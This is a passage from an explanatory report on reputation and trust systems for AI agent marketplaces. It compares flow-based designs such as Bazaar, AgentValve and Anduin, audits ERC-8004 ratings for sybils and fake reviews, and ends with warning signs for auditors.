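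Bazaar links two users when they complete a sale, and the capacity of the link is the total value of their successful sales. Before each purchase, it calculates the flow from the buyer to the seller and flags the sale if the flow is smaller than the price. Otherwise, it holds capacity equal to the price. If A buys something for $10 from D, a stranger, Bazaar might hold $2 on a route through B and $8 on a route through C. If A is satisfied, Bazaar releases the hold and adds a $10 link between A and D. If A complains, it permanently removes the held capacity. If A gives a neutral report, or no report by the deadline, it releases the hold without adding a link.

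In the translation example, the buyer's first $25 payment puts the only route on hold, so the other 49 have to wait. If the first translator cheats, the buyer loses $25 instead of $1,250.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of records from five categories of eBay's British site, with nearly nine million pieces of feedback. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good sales, depending on the category. They estimate that it would have flagged £164,792 worth of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback may only have changed their minds. The test of good sales also left out anyone with fewer than five transactions, and Bazaar would probably have flagged newer users more often because they have fewer links.

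### A limit that doesn't deter

Bazaar guarantees that a group of cheats can't steal more than the value of their successful sales to people outside the group. This limit still allows substantial theft in the worked example, where an agent that handles $1,000 honestly in one period gains $1,000 of capacity, which it can use to steal $800 in the next. If customers relied on the limit alone, alternating between honest work and theft would be worth about $8,821 to the agent, compared with $2,000 for permanent honesty and $16,000 for stealing in every period.

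The limit works best against people who want to steal without doing honest work, such as the owner of the 260 accounts. Against a business that can easily do both, the market still needs either a deposit or customers who read the complaints.

### How AgentValve reserves trust

Bazaar depends on an operator who sees every sale and keeps the records. AgentValve gives this job to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, so it can work in a market with no operator.

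Suppose agent E wants to pay C $5. E has no link to C, but E trusts B and B trusts C. E's software finds this route in the public records and submits it with the payment. If both links have at least $5 available, the contract sends the money straight to C and reserves $5 on each link in the same step, so that no other payment can rely on the same trust. Otherwise, the payment doesn't go through.

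E's feedback has the same effects as in Bazaar. Praise releases the reservation and adds $5 to E's trust in C. A neutral report or silence only releases the reservation, and a complaint permanently removes $5 from both links. These links have a direction, unlike Bazaar's, so E's praise doesn't make C trust E.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, honest agents could lose no more than the total capacity of the links that lead from them to cheats. Every payment from an honest agent to a cheat has to cross those links, and it reserves at least its own value on them. Two payments can't reserve the same capacity, so the payments awaiting feedback, plus any that the contract could still accept, can't exceed the total, however many sybils there are.

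A cheat can also do damage as a buyer by paying through honest agents and then complaining about good work, since each false complaint destroys some of the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this by capping the length of a route and by giving a buyer trust only after it has paid an honest provider. If routes can have up to 16 links, every dollar the cheat has paid to honest agents can destroy at most $15 of capacity between them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a route that reached this maximum. On a graph of real payments, the average damage peaked at about $3.60.

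That graph had 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links, based on Ethereum payments between the owners from January to August 2026. To test the limit on losses, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 sybils to one side of a cut. Under two simple rules that added up everyone's positive feedback, the sybils could take 10,000 times as much as one identity could. Under AgentValve, adding sybils didn't change the amount they could take. This mainly confirms that the software behaves as the proof predicts, because the test kept the capacity of the cut fixed. It doesn't show how much capacity honest agents in a real market would give to cheats by mistake, which is the more important question.

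### What it costs to use

When the buyer already has a direct link to the provider, the contract's check and the transfer together cost between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. Direct links should be common, since 87% of the payments in the graph were repeats between the same two owners. A single route with eight links costs up to about $0.56. These fees are small for a $50 translation but many times larger than a one-cent payment, so a cheaper blockchain would help with very small payments.

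A more serious obstacle is that most agents have no route to one another. In the Ethereum graph, only 1.8% of possible buyer-provider pairs had one. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 requests from connected pairs, none for more than about $12. For 44% of these requests, the links between the two owners couldn't carry the payment. Even with the most generous limits on routes, only half of the requests succeeded. Nearly all requests succeeded in artificial graphs where every agent had six outgoing links, so AgentValve may become practical as the market grows. At present it would block most first purchases, including most honest ones.

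### Ratings from a buyer's own payments

Anduin, the flow-based rating system for x402 payments, works from past payments, so it needs neither feedback nor a new way of paying. Ramji and colleagues tried three versions of the flow calculation. Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each.

- **Strict flow** gives the new provider a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 link.
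- **Summed flow** treats the two customers separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a score of 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the buyer's link by the number of customers the two providers share. The link can then carry 8, and the score is 8.

The table compares these with simpler rules for the same 813 test buyers. Accuracy is how often a buyer's next new provider was ranked first. The costs are for getting a fake provider into first place, or into the top 25, on every list.

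| Rule | Accuracy | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount that shared customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Strict flow is inaccurate because no provider's score can exceed what the buyer has spent, and many providers reach that ceiling. It produced ties for 78% of the buyers. Amplified flow breaks the ties and makes first place more expensive to fake. But it gives much less protection to an agent that looks beyond the first result, since a cheat could enter the top 25 for about 68 cents per buyer.

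Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, a fake provider's score can't exceed what the cheat has paid to honest providers. They got slightly better accuracy, 25.5%, by counting the days on which a customer paid a provider rather than the dollars paid. A cheat can't raise that count by spending more in a day, but can still raise it by making payments over many days.

Anduin doesn't reserve any trust, so it doesn't limit total losses. A hundred buyers could follow the same bad recommendation on the same day, and each could lose everything it paid. A market could use Anduin to choose a provider and AgentValve to decide how much to risk on that provider.

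### Where the guarantees can fail

AgentValve starts from a set of agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without any links of its own. A dishonest TrustRoot could therefore recommend a cheat to every new buyer, and the proof wouldn't limit the damage. Even a market with no operator depends on whoever chooses the TrustRoots.

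Anduin's proof assumes the cheat doesn't own any provider the buyer already pays. But a cheat could sell a useful data feed for one cent and become a familiar provider after one purchase. Sybils could then pay both the data feed and a fake provider, and all the money would stay with the cheat. Strict flow would still limit the benefit to the one cent the buyer had spent on the feed. Amplified flow, the most accurate version, is the easiest to exploit in this way because it would multiply that cent by the number of sybils.

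Payments are also weaker evidence of quality than they seem. In Anduin's data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, which shows that the buyer tried the service, but not that they liked it. Many payments may not be real purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain. They found that 21% went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those groups may be companies doing ordinary bookkeeping, but their payments don't show that an outside customer chose the service.

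Faking a purchase is cheap because the companies that relay x402 payments cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that these companies could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Flow methods resist this fairly well, since payments among a cheat's own wallets don't create a route from an honest buyer. Anduin's accuracy figures are more doubtful, because some of the 813 test buyers may have been wallets owned by the same operator as the provider they paid next. Predicting those buyers' choices would be weak evidence of which services are good.

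Bazaar and AgentValve avoid part of this problem because a link grows only after the buyer reports that the work was good. This safeguard depends on the buyer being able to spot bad work before the deadline for feedback. If a translator invents a clause in a contract and the client discovers it a year later, the translator will already have its capacity back. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cheats could cause repeated losses in this way. They prove a limit on what honest agents can lose at one moment, but not on their total losses over a year.

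### Getting the first customer

A newcomer has no links, so under any of these systems it needs another way to get started. Bazaar offers two. Friends who already use the market can vouch for a new user, and they lose some of their own capacity if the newcomer cheats. A newcomer without such friends can leave a deposit with the operator, who creates links of the same total value to random users. The newcomer can't steal more than the deposit without first doing honest business, and it loses the deposit if it steals.

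AgentValve charges new providers a nonrefundable fee. A provider that pays $10 receives $10 of trust from a TrustRoot, and the same total fee buys the same total trust whether one agent pays it or fifty sybils share it. The provider's capacity can then grow, because every satisfied buyer adds a link. In the best case, where all buyers can reach the provider through existing links, its capacity doubles with each round of sales, so it would take seven rounds to get from $10 to the $1,000 that the agent in the worked example handles. This penalty is mild for newcomers, including cheats who are willing to do seven rounds of honest work.

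Anduin gives a new provider no rating until one of the buyer's fellow customers has tried it. For buyers with no history, Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a vetted list of providers. One payment starts a buyer's history, but many buyers never add to it. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days before the test, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month. Accuracy among the 813 who tried another provider may be a poor guide to accuracy among the rest.

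### Limiting a loss without finding the culprit

Post and colleagues stress that Bazaar limits what sybils and cheats can take but doesn't detect them. That is often enough when payments are small and frequent. A buyer can send thousands of one-cent payments to unknown agents and accept the occasional theft. The market's operator doesn't have to collect passports or work out whether fifty bad translators are one person. SumUp, another system that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses the same approach to limit the influence of votes, so it might help a forum whose operators can't tell whose agents are voting.

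But because AgentValve never identifies the thief, it responds to a buyer's complaint by removing capacity from every link on the route, including links between honest agents. Those agents may then be unable to make purchases they could have made the day before. The limit on losses applies to honest agents as a group, so one buyer could suffer the whole loss.

The culprit can pay another entry fee and come back under a name that nobody connects with the theft. A dollar limit also doesn't help with harm that involves no payment, such as MJ Rathbun's article, and when money is lost, the limit doesn't return any of it to the victim.

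## Auditing a reputation system before relying on it

A market's published rules don't show how many ratings are genuine or how often thieves come back under new names, so anyone who plans to rely on the ratings has to check the data. Xiong, Li and colleagues did this in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) for ERC-8004, the standard under which each registered agent collects its own ratings on a blockchain. They gathered registrations and ratings from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, covering the period from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026.

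They argue that a score is worth trusting only if it meets four conditions: the ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale, a few bad ratings can't change it much, each rating comes from a real dealing, and manipulating the score costs more than it gains. These conditions aren't specific to blockchains, so an auditor can apply them to any system that shows strangers a score, though it makes sense to check first that there are agents to rate.

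### Checking that the agents exist

The three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service, and listing a service doesn't prove that it works. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never linked to a file. Most registrations on BNB Smart Chain did link to one, but 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain, used the same template describing a trading agent.

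*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity. ASPERN, a site that tracks agents and the money they manage, had counted 941,317 registrations by October 2026, but only 22% had a readable description. It tried to contact 2,579 of the computers that host agents, and 683 responded.

An empty registration may be only a reserved name, or it may be a spare identity like the one that made theft profitable in the worked example. It is more worrying if it already has ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a single standard test of whether an agent is live and giving no reputation to agents that fail it. An auditor can also give small jobs to a random sample of agents.

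### Whether the numbers can be compared

ERC-8004 lets a reviewer submit almost any number and label it with any tag. Reviewers use the number for scores out of 100, scores out of 5, yes-or-no answers, response times and amounts of money. On Base, 764 of the values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenues. Scales can differ even within a single tag. The ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some reviewers were apparently scoring out of 5. If two clients give an agent 5 out of 5 and a third gives it 95 out of 100, the average of the raw numbers is 35.

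Xiong and colleagues want a public list of tags that sets each tag's unit, its range, and whether higher is better. The contract would then reject numbers outside a tag's range.

Even a common scale doesn't help if everyone gets the same score. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, by Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, covers the ratings of about 200,000 properties in 2015 and a million in 2018, leaving out any with fewer than three reviews. The share with at least 4.5 stars out of 5 was 94% in 2015 and 91% in 2018. Only 26% of hotels on TripAdvisor were rated that highly in 2015.

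Fraud is an unlikely explanation for Airbnb's high ratings, because Airbnb accepts reviews only after a confirmed stay, while TripAdvisor asks for no proof. Guests may choose places they already expect to like, keep quiet about bad stays, or fear a bad review from the host in return. Airbnb tried to remove that fear in 2014 by hiding each review until both the guest and the host had written one or 14 days had passed, but an experiment found little effect on ratings.

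An auditor can learn more by comparing the same party's ratings in two places. Zervas and colleagues matched about 2,000 properties that appeared on two sites and found only a weak correlation between their ratings. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation for agents rated on two blockchains. The correlation was 0.05 among 159 agents on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 among 28 on both Ethereum and Base. The reviewers may have cared about different things, but a client can't tell from either score alone whether an agent is good in general.

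### How few ratings it takes to move a score

If a system averages its ratings and sets no limit on their size, one rating can produce any score. For an agent with n ratings that average m, the single rating that moves the average to a target τ is

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

Suppose an agent has 20 ratings that average 85, and its owner wants to raise the average to 90. One more rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 85 = 190 would do it. A long record doesn't protect the average, because the ERC-8004 contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

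With a maximum rating of V, the owner needs several ratings:

k = n(τ − m) / (V − τ), rounded up.

If the maximum is 100, that is 20 × 5 / 10 = 10 ratings. Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, typically $0.0027 on Base, so all ten cost less than three cents there. They would cost about four cents on BNB Smart Chain and 55 cents on Ethereum.

An attacker needs fewer ratings to sabotage this agent's score than to inflate it. Ten perfect ratings raise it by five points, but two ratings of zero lower it by more than seven. Any average that is already high has this weakness, because a new rating can be further below it than above it.

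Most agents are even easier to promote, because they have so few ratings. Rated agents average two ratings on Ethereum and about four on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many perfect ratings would raise each agent's score to 90, using only tags that seem to be on a 100-point scale. The typical agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

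They suggest using the median rating, or an average that leaves out extreme values, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The median prevents a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but someone who can create reviewers freely can still manipulate it by creating as many as there are honest ones.

| How the system calculates the score | Fake ratings needed to lift 85 to 90 | Cost on Base |
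|---|---|---|
| Average, no maximum | 1 | $0.003 |
| Average, maximum of 100 | 10 | $0.027 |
| Median, maximum of 100 | At most 20 | $0.054 |
| Average, maximum of 100, one rating per principal | 10, from different principals | The price of ten accepted identities |

The contract's averaging function requires clients to list which reviewers to include, but Xiong and colleagues say the services meant to help clients choose don't exist yet.

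Some companies publish their own scores instead, and an auditor should work through the formula. QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives client feedback a weight of 50%, resistance to sybils 20%, and reliability and independent validation 15% each. An agent with no sybil resistance could still score 80 out of 100. Where there is no validation registry, the weight of client feedback rises to about 59%. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains they studied.

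### Evidence of a real dealing

Reviewers on ERC-8004 rarely attach the optional evidence to their ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of the ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a particular task. They also found that only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, so this doesn't prove that their ratings are false, but a stranger can't tell whether they are.

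Accepting ratings only from paying customers may not keep out fake ones, because sellers have found a way around Amazon's "verified purchase" label. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, and followed about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. At any time there were about 23 such groups, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 requests a day.

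A seller posts a photograph of the product and some search terms. A reviewer finds the product on Amazon, buys it, usually waits about ten days, and writes a detailed five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Because the purchase is real, the "verified purchase" label doesn't help identify these reviews. Of the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products, 98% were verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up.

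When sellers bought reviews, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 before falling back within two to four weeks. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for new products. This rise is evidence, according to He and colleagues, that the bought reviews had mostly helped poor products.

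Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews but took more than 100 days on average, while half the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. An auditor who counts only the currently displayed reviews will miss this delay. It is better to save copies of the ratings every few days and measure how long the operator takes to remove the bad ones.

### What manipulation costs and what it gains

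A fake Amazon review is fairly expensive, mainly because the seller gives away the product. Sherry He and colleagues calculate that if a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller loses roughly $19 per review, which is the $15 plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission. Each extra sale to a genuine customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes about eight.

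Sellers who buy fake reviews seem to get their money back. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which spoiled the campaigns of 74 products that had started recruiting fake reviewers at about that time. Sherry He and colleagues compared these with products that had recruited at other times and found that the bought reviews significantly improved sales. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) later modelled the whole market in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, they estimated that fake reviews raise unit sales by 27.2% for sellers who buy them and cut honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%.

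A fake rating on Base costs $0.0027, about one seven-thousandth of the price of that $19 review. Xiong and colleagues compare this fee with the payments that agents on Base had received, which had a median of $0.70, or 259 times the fee. They left out agents with no traceable payments, so the typical registered agent has probably earned less. Past income is also only a rough guide to what a cheat could gain, because people who fake a score hope to win business the agent hasn't had yet.

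A more direct test is to compare the cost of fake ratings with the gain from theft. In the worked example, theft brings in $700 more than a period of honest work. If a thief needs ten fake ratings, each has to cost more than $70 to make the plan unprofitable, which is about 26,000 times the fee on Base. Even at Amazon's prices, ten ratings would cost only $194. An auditor should therefore ask how much money a good score lets an agent handle, because a system that is safe for one-cent purchases may be useless for $1,000 contracts.

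Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Reviewers could put up a deposit that they lose if a rating proves false, or the system could weight ratings by the money that changed hands. Flow-based methods like Zhang and colleagues' follow a similar principle.

### Finding sybils through their first funder

ERC-8004 stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still do so from a second account, or wallet. That wallet needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, though, and the blockchain records who sent it.

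Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first sent it funds, then traced that sender's wallet the same way, and so on. If wallet A funded B and B funded C, B and C belong to the same group. They also joined groups on different blockchains that shared an address, and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
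| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some agents still had a few ratings after the removal. The flagged ratings had raised these agents' scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base.

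The method comes from airdrops, in which a new project gives free tokens to its early users and some people open many wallets, called sybils, to collect more than their share. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, looked for wallets that received tokens from the same source and then behaved alike. Liu (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, also used the times of each wallet's first and last transactions. On a set of 193,701 addresses, including 23,240 sybils, the 2025 method caught more than 90% of the sybils, and more than 90% of the addresses it flagged were sybils.

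Xiong and colleagues give no such error rate for ERC-8004, but some of the reviewer groups they describe behave very oddly. On Ethereum, one source funded nine reviewers, who wrote 90 ratings of the same three agents, nearly all with a score of 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funding source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain.

### Whom the test gets wrong

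People can share a first funder without working together. An employer may fund its staff, and a platform may pay its new users' first fees. Many people buy their first currency from an exchange, which may send it to thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but an exchange's wallet is usually an ordinary account, so the rule as they describe it could group the exchange's customers together.

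Platforms do act for many separate users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent registrations on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. These were registrations, not reviews, but an auditor who treated everything from that account as coming from one party would have made thousands of mistakes.

Ratings with proof of payment raise a similar doubt. The test flagged 713 of the 770 on Base, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proof means little, because reviewers can write whatever they like in the proof-of-payment field. Yet 669 of these ratings refer to real payments, almost all into the escrow account of one marketplace for agents. Cheats may have hired their own agents through that marketplace, or copied the details of other people's payments from the public record. But some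 flagged reviewers could be genuine customers whose wallets were funded by the same source.

It is also hard to explain the flagged ratings that lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain as owners promoting their own agents. Some could come from a monitoring service that checks thousands of agents from several wallets. Its ratings might be honest, but they would still be one party's opinion.

The test misses sybils too. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, so the rule didn't cover them. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who had operated the contract. Now that the method is public, a careful cheat can also fund each wallet from a different source.

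Errors matter more when honest reviewers outnumber the cheats. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) tested another method on the Amazon products. Sellers who buy reviews draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, so their products have unusually many reviewers in common. Using this pattern alone, a program caught 80% of the products that had bought reviews and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. If 100 products out of 1,000 had bought reviews, the program would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 144 others.

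He and colleagues therefore advise against bans, which would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned. They suggest showing suspected products lower in search results instead. Innocent agents face the same danger on Base, where 96% of rated agents had at least one flagged rating. With so many affected, a flagged rating is very weak evidence that an agent's owner arranged it.

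### One voice for each group

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address. The registry would group reviewers by verified identity, or by source of funds as a proxy for identity, and cap what each group can contribute. The ban on rating one's own agent would extend to every wallet in the owner's group.

If reviewers are wrongly grouped together, capping the group's influence does less harm than deleting its ratings. Suppose an agent has 15 ratings of 100 from wallets with the same funder, and five ratings averaging 60 from unconnected wallets. The plain average is 90. Deleting the group lowers it to 60, while capping the group by counting it as one reviewer lowers it to about 67. With the cap, the 15 keep some influence if they were honest customers of the same exchange. An auditor who can't tell whether they were should calculate all three averages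 and rely on the agent only if the lowest is good enough.

However, funding trails are a weak basis for a permanent rule. A cheat who needs ten ratings would need ten sources of funds, but withdrawing money from several exchange accounts is fairly easy. Where a good score is worth hundreds of dollars, the registry would need verified identities. Xiong and colleagues haven't tested their recommendations, and say future work should test them against cheats who adapt.

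### What cheap identities change

Many of these problems are old. *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, catalogued threats to such systems. Bunched scores, paid praise and second accounts were common on sites for people long before agents had registries. The mixed scales on ERC-8004 exist because reviewers can record anything, and would be just as confusing if every reviewer were human.

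Cheap identities make fake praise thousands of times cheaper and make sabotage practical. He et al. saw Amazon sellers buying only positive reviews. To attack a rival, a seller would have to pay full price for the rival's product, and customers who left the rival might go to a different seller. On ERC-8004, however, a bad rating costs the same as a good one.

On Amazon, a large number of reviews is one of the better signs that a rating is credible, according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of work by Gandhi and colleagues. It is weaker evidence on Base, where a thousand ratings cost $2.70. The Amazon method of looking for shared reviewers is also less reliable there, because it depends on a shortage of people willing to write fakes. Someone with unlimited wallets can use each one once and leave no overlap to find, although tracing the money that paid the fees may still expose them.

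### Warning signs

An auditor needs the individual ratings, not just the averages. Blockchains publish them, but many companies don't. Airbnb, for instance, shows a property's average rating and the text of each review, but not the star rating that came with each review. With the operator's permission, the auditor should also try to cheat by opening a second identity, rating an agent from it and seeing whether anybody notices.

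| Warning sign | What it implies about the design |
|---|---|
| Agents with no working service have ratings | The ratings belong to registrations, and some owners may be preparing spare identities |
| Nearly every score is close to the maximum | The score may expose a terrible agent but can't rank the others |
| New accounts get the same terms as established ones | Whitewashing is free, so a separate record won't deter theft |
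| Ratings carry over unmarked when the owner or model changes | The record follows the name, and a buyer can exploit trust that somebody else earned |
| Reviewers appear, rate a batch of agents and vanish | The system counts accounts, whatever it claims about counting people |
| The auditor's second identity gets its own vote or allowance | Per-principal limits hold only for people who don't try to evade them |
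| An agent's offences don't affect its principal's standing | If new agents still get the principal's credit, a dishonest principal can replace each disgraced agent with a trusted one |
| Most agents lose all their ratings when linked reviewers count once or not at all | Clients should treat those agents as newcomers |
| Faking a good score costs less than the theft it makes possible | Ratings can't protect clients at these stakes without a deposit or a cap on losses |
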